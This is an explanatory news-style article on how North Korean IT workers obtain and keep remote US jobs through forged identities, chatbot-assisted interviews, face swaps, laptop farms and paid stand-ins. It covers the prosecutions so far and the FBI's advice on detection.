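Some North Korean workers digitally change their faces during live job interviews, the FBI reported in January 2025. But the interview is only one step in getting and keeping a job under a false name. At most of the other steps, the workers rely on forged documents, chatbots and people they pay. In 2026, the FBI said they were increasingly using paid people in interviews too.

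### One hiring fraud, step by step

A case the Justice Department announced in January 2025 covers most of the steps in the scheme. Prosecutors accused two North Koreans, Jin Sung-Il and Pak Jin-Song, and three helpers of obtaining work from at least 64 American companies over a little more than six years.

The workers first need an identity, which mostly means documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants in *United States of America vs. Jin Sung-Il* used forged and stolen papers, including US passports that carried a real American's details. A helper may also have lent Jin a name, since the indictment lists "Pedro Alonso" among his aliases and one of the helpers is a Mexican citizen called Pedro Ernesto Alonso De Los Reyes. *People, Process, Personas*, a June 2026 investigation by the security company Nisos, describes another group of workers that bought identity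 packages and accounts for $20 to $200 per item.

North Korean workers use chatbots for much of the application process. In *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future describes a custom ChatGPT assistant that other North Korean workers used to fit résumés to job descriptions. Some of these workers sent at least 60 applications a day. Applicants still need people to vouch for them, and the workers Nisos followed gave one another references under their false names. In the January case, Erick Ntekereze Prince, one of the American helpers, used his company Taggcar to fraudulently supply workers to employers.

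At the interview, a worker may show their own face and get help from a chatbot, use a deepfake to change their face, or send a stand-in. After making an offer, the employer may ask for a drug test or fingerprints, which software can't supply. SecurityWeek reported that three other Americans who pleaded guilty to lending their identities had helped workers get through such screening, including drug tests.

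The employer then posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. Prince and another American, Emanuel Ashtor, received these laptops at their own homes and installed remote access software on them without permission. A home that keeps several employers' laptops online in this way is called a laptop farm. Nisos saw inside one after a suspected North Korean applied for a job at the company in June 2025. Nisos went along with the application and shipped a rigged laptop. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the laptop's camera showed a closet stacked with machines.

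Some laptop farms are now smaller. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that American agents seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 Texas homes in September 2026, an average of fewer than five per home. This fits the FBI's observation that workers have spread their laptops over more farms so that they lose fewer in a single raid.

Once the laptop is online, the worker controls it from abroad through ordinary remote desktop software or a small device such as a PiKVM. This device connects to the laptop in place of a screen, keyboard and mouse and passes their signals over the internet. It works even before the laptop has started up, and company security software has trouble detecting it. The worker may do the job or pay a freelancer a fraction of the salary to do it.

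The salary goes into accounts that the group controls. In the January case, payments from ten of the 64 companies totaled at least $866,255, and the defendants laundered most of the money through a Chinese bank account. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85–90% of what such workers earn.

Theft and extortion may follow, though the Justice Department did not allege extortion when it announced this case. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), the workers almost always take company data, because most of them have to record their screens to account for their work. Some have demanded money after losing the job and threatened to leak what they had taken. The workers have also used human helpers at this stage, paying Americans to show up at companies and intimidate them.

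### How the January case stands, and how large the scheme is

Prince pleaded guilty, and in May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit the $89,000 that the workers had paid him. According to the Justice Department, Ashtor was then awaiting trial, Alonso De Los Reyes was awaiting extradition, and Jin and Pak were fugitives. By then, the department said the companies had paid the impostors more than $943,069 in salaries and spent over $1 million on clean-up.

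Other cases have been much larger. The table's figures for Christina Chapman come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), and those for Kejia and Zhenxing Wang come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The figures for the newest case come from Otto's *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (2026).

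| Case | Companies | Revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, Pak and three helpers | at least 64 | more than $943,069 | Prince: 18 months in prison |
| Chapman | more than 300 | more than $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Wang and Wang | more than 100 | more than $5 million | Both sentenced |
| Bostelle, Pena Carrillo and others | more than 70 | about $3 million | Charged in October 2026 |

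The four cases add up to about $26 million over several years. The US Treasury put the revenue from such schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. So these prosecutions cover a small part of the scheme, and probably an unrepresentative one, because American police can arrest a helper who keeps laptops in a closet far more easily than a programmer in China. Court records will therefore contain a lot about the helpers and little about what the workers did on camera.

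### What the workers do on camera

Some of the best evidence about the interviews comes from the workers' own recordings. Recorded Future found strong evidence that the workers it studied recorded all their video calls. In these videos, software transcribed the interviewer's questions, and the workers pasted them into ChatGPT and read out the answers. They often repeated an answer word for word even when it was wrong. Each false identity had its own ChatGPT assistant, which kept the life story consistent across interviews.

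Recorded Future describes no live face swaps in its account of these interviews. The workers used a face-swapping service called insertFace, but for profile photos. The company thinks workers have stopped avoiding the camera and now use AI tools to offset the risk. It cites the FBI's January 2025 warning, rather than its own recordings, for face swaps during interviews.

Nisos saw something similar with its own applicant, whose eyes moved across the screen as if reading. The interviewers invented a hurricane and asked how it had affected the applicant's supposed home in Florida. The applicant reported minor rain and wind. A question like this can expose someone who is lying about where they live, even if the interviewer notices nothing wrong with their face or voice.

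The group that Nisos later investigated had 22 members, who sent at least 166,893 applications between December 2024 and September 2025. They took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 offers, according to SecurityBrief US, or roughly one offer for every 285 interviews. The group does not appear to have had a reliable disguise, although genuine candidates also fail most interviews and one job may take several rounds. It applied for so many jobs that it could fail nearly every interview and still get offers. In its summary, Nisos mentions AI coaching, accent training and software that let a second person feed technical answers to the one being interviewed, but it does not mention live face swaps.

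The security company ESET has found North Korean workers using face swaps during live video to look like the people they are impersonating, Biometric Update reports. ESET calls this an injection attack because the altered video reaches the meeting program as though it came from the webcam. The finding supports the FBI's January 2025 statement and goes further than what Microsoft had seen by October 2024.

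Hardware that could carry a face swap may have another purpose. In August 2026 the security company Huntress investigated a worker whose laptop had a PiKVM attached and, days later, a video capture card, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). A capture card takes video from another device and can pass it to Zoom as a webcam picture. CrowdStrike, another security company, told Otto's publication that workers had been disguising such cards as webcams since May. A worker could use one to show a false face, but a worker abroad may also need one just to appear in the meeting, because the laptop and its built-in camera are somewhere else.

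### Changing the photograph instead of the face

It is easier for workers to alter the photo on a document than to alter their face on camera. The group that Nisos investigated obtained driver's licences through state websites, probably genuine ones issued on false pretences, and then changed the photos to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test. That person could then appear on camera undisguised. Security Alliance found an AI-edited picture in a worker's folder called "My Photo" and was able to show the original image that the new features came from.

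The trick fails if the employer finds a picture of the real person. In another Huntress case from August 2026, a sales and marketing employee appeared to have combined a different face with the name, birth date and location of someone whose arrest the police had published. The police had also published a mugshot, so anyone who searched for the name could compare the faces. A live face swap of the kind ESET describes would get around this by making the applicant look like the real person. Workers therefore have a reason to use live swaps in some interviews, even if they can manage without them in most.

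None of this gives a rate for live face swaps, and the published figures tend to measure something else. Fox News' *North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026) cites a security company that uncovers one or two suspected workers a day, whatever method they used. Pindrop, which sells software that detects deepfakes, quotes a claim by the research firm Gartner in writing about the scheme that deepfakes have hit two in three organisations, but that figure covers far more than job interviews. Recorded Future, Nisos and CrowdStrike also have a commercial interest, but they sell threat intelligence or background investigations, so they gain less from blaming deepfakes in particular.

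The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes a separate North Korean fraud, "FaceStealer", in which hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency by luring people into fake video meetings and playing them webcam footage of earlier victims. The fraud did not involve job applications, and although the hackers had begun to make deepfakes, they still relied overwhelmingly on real footage.

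### Paying someone else to appear

On 31 July 2026, agencies from 11 countries published a joint warning on the FBI's website, the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The warning signs they list include video that appears "manipulated or artificially generated", photo IDs that don't match, and a refusal to join video meetings. They don't estimate how often any of these occurs. They write that workers are increasingly likely to have other people take part in interviews, or even meet the employer in person. This could undermine the agencies' own advice to use in-person interviews as a stricter check.

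According to the FBI's notice of 13 October 2026, North Korean workers look for Americans who are short of money and pay them to appear on camera, take interviews, verify false identities or provide a urine sample. They also post fake freelance jobs that involve attending an interview on someone's behalf, so helpers may not know who they are working for. Other workers hire freelancers in South Asia or West Africa for the interviews. The FBI says the workers are turning to helpers partly because companies have become better at detecting them.

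Helpers' pay roughly indicates how useful they are. Recorded Future found workers offering 10% of their earnings to people willing to rent out a freelance account and a computer. When an American poses as the employee and a North Korean does the work out of sight, Nisos thinks the two probably split the pay evenly. If workers could rely on live face swaps in interviews and meetings, they would have less reason to give up half a salary.

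An American helper gives the North Korean worker a face for the interview, but also fluent English, a real address and someone who can take a drug test. A better face swap would replace only the face, so even if live deepfakes become very convincing, workers will probably keep paying helpers, though they may need them for fewer tasks.

### "Identity in depth"

An employer who looks for flaws in the video will miss a stand-in. According to KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes*, the FBI advised employers in July 2025 to keep images from the interview and compare them with later meetings. This can expose a stand-in who attends only the interview, but it does not help when the same American attends every meeting.

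In October 2026 the FBI recommended a broader approach that it calls "identity in depth". The name echoes "defence in depth", the computer security practice of using several layers of protection so that one failure does not let an attacker in. Here the layers are identity checks that continue throughout the person's employment. The FBI wrote that no single indicator can reliably identify a North Korean worker, because much of what these workers do looks like ordinary remote work. It wants employers to consider together signs that would mean little individually.

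Most of the behaviours that the FBI lists for companies appear after hiring. They include remote desktop software, devices like the PiKVM, downloads unrelated to the job, and frequent changes of bank account or address. None of them is a visual flaw in an interview. For the hiring stage, the FBI suggests a US passport, several forms of identification, live verification or E-Verify, the government's system for checking that a person may work in the United States. It also wants IT, security, personnel staff and managers to share what they notice. A manager may know that an employee keeps missing meetings, and the IT department may know that someone is controlling the laptop from elsewhere, but neither fact looks very suspicious on its own.

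A made-up example shows why combining weak signs can work. Suppose an employer has 1,000 remote employees, ten of whom are impostors, and three signs each appear in 60% of impostors and 10% of genuine employees. If the employer investigates everyone with one particular sign, it will look into six impostors and 99 genuine employees. It could instead investigate only those with at least two of the three signs. If the signs are independent, the chance of having at least two is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%, for an impostor and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, for a genuine employee. The employer would then look into six or seven impostors and only about 28 genuine employees.

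The method is weaker than the example suggests because real signs are not independent. A programmer who likes remote desktop software is also more likely than most people to own a device like the PiKVM, so finding both signs may be little more evidence than finding one. Even in the example, about four out of five people under investigation have done nothing wrong.

The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an "unusually high" risk of false positives, which can harm genuine employees and screen out qualified applicants. Lists of banned names are a particularly poor tool because a listed name may belong to someone whose identity the workers stole, and who may need a job too. The FBI therefore treats a combination of weak signs as grounds for a closer look, and tells employers to adjust their checks as they learn which suspicions prove correct.
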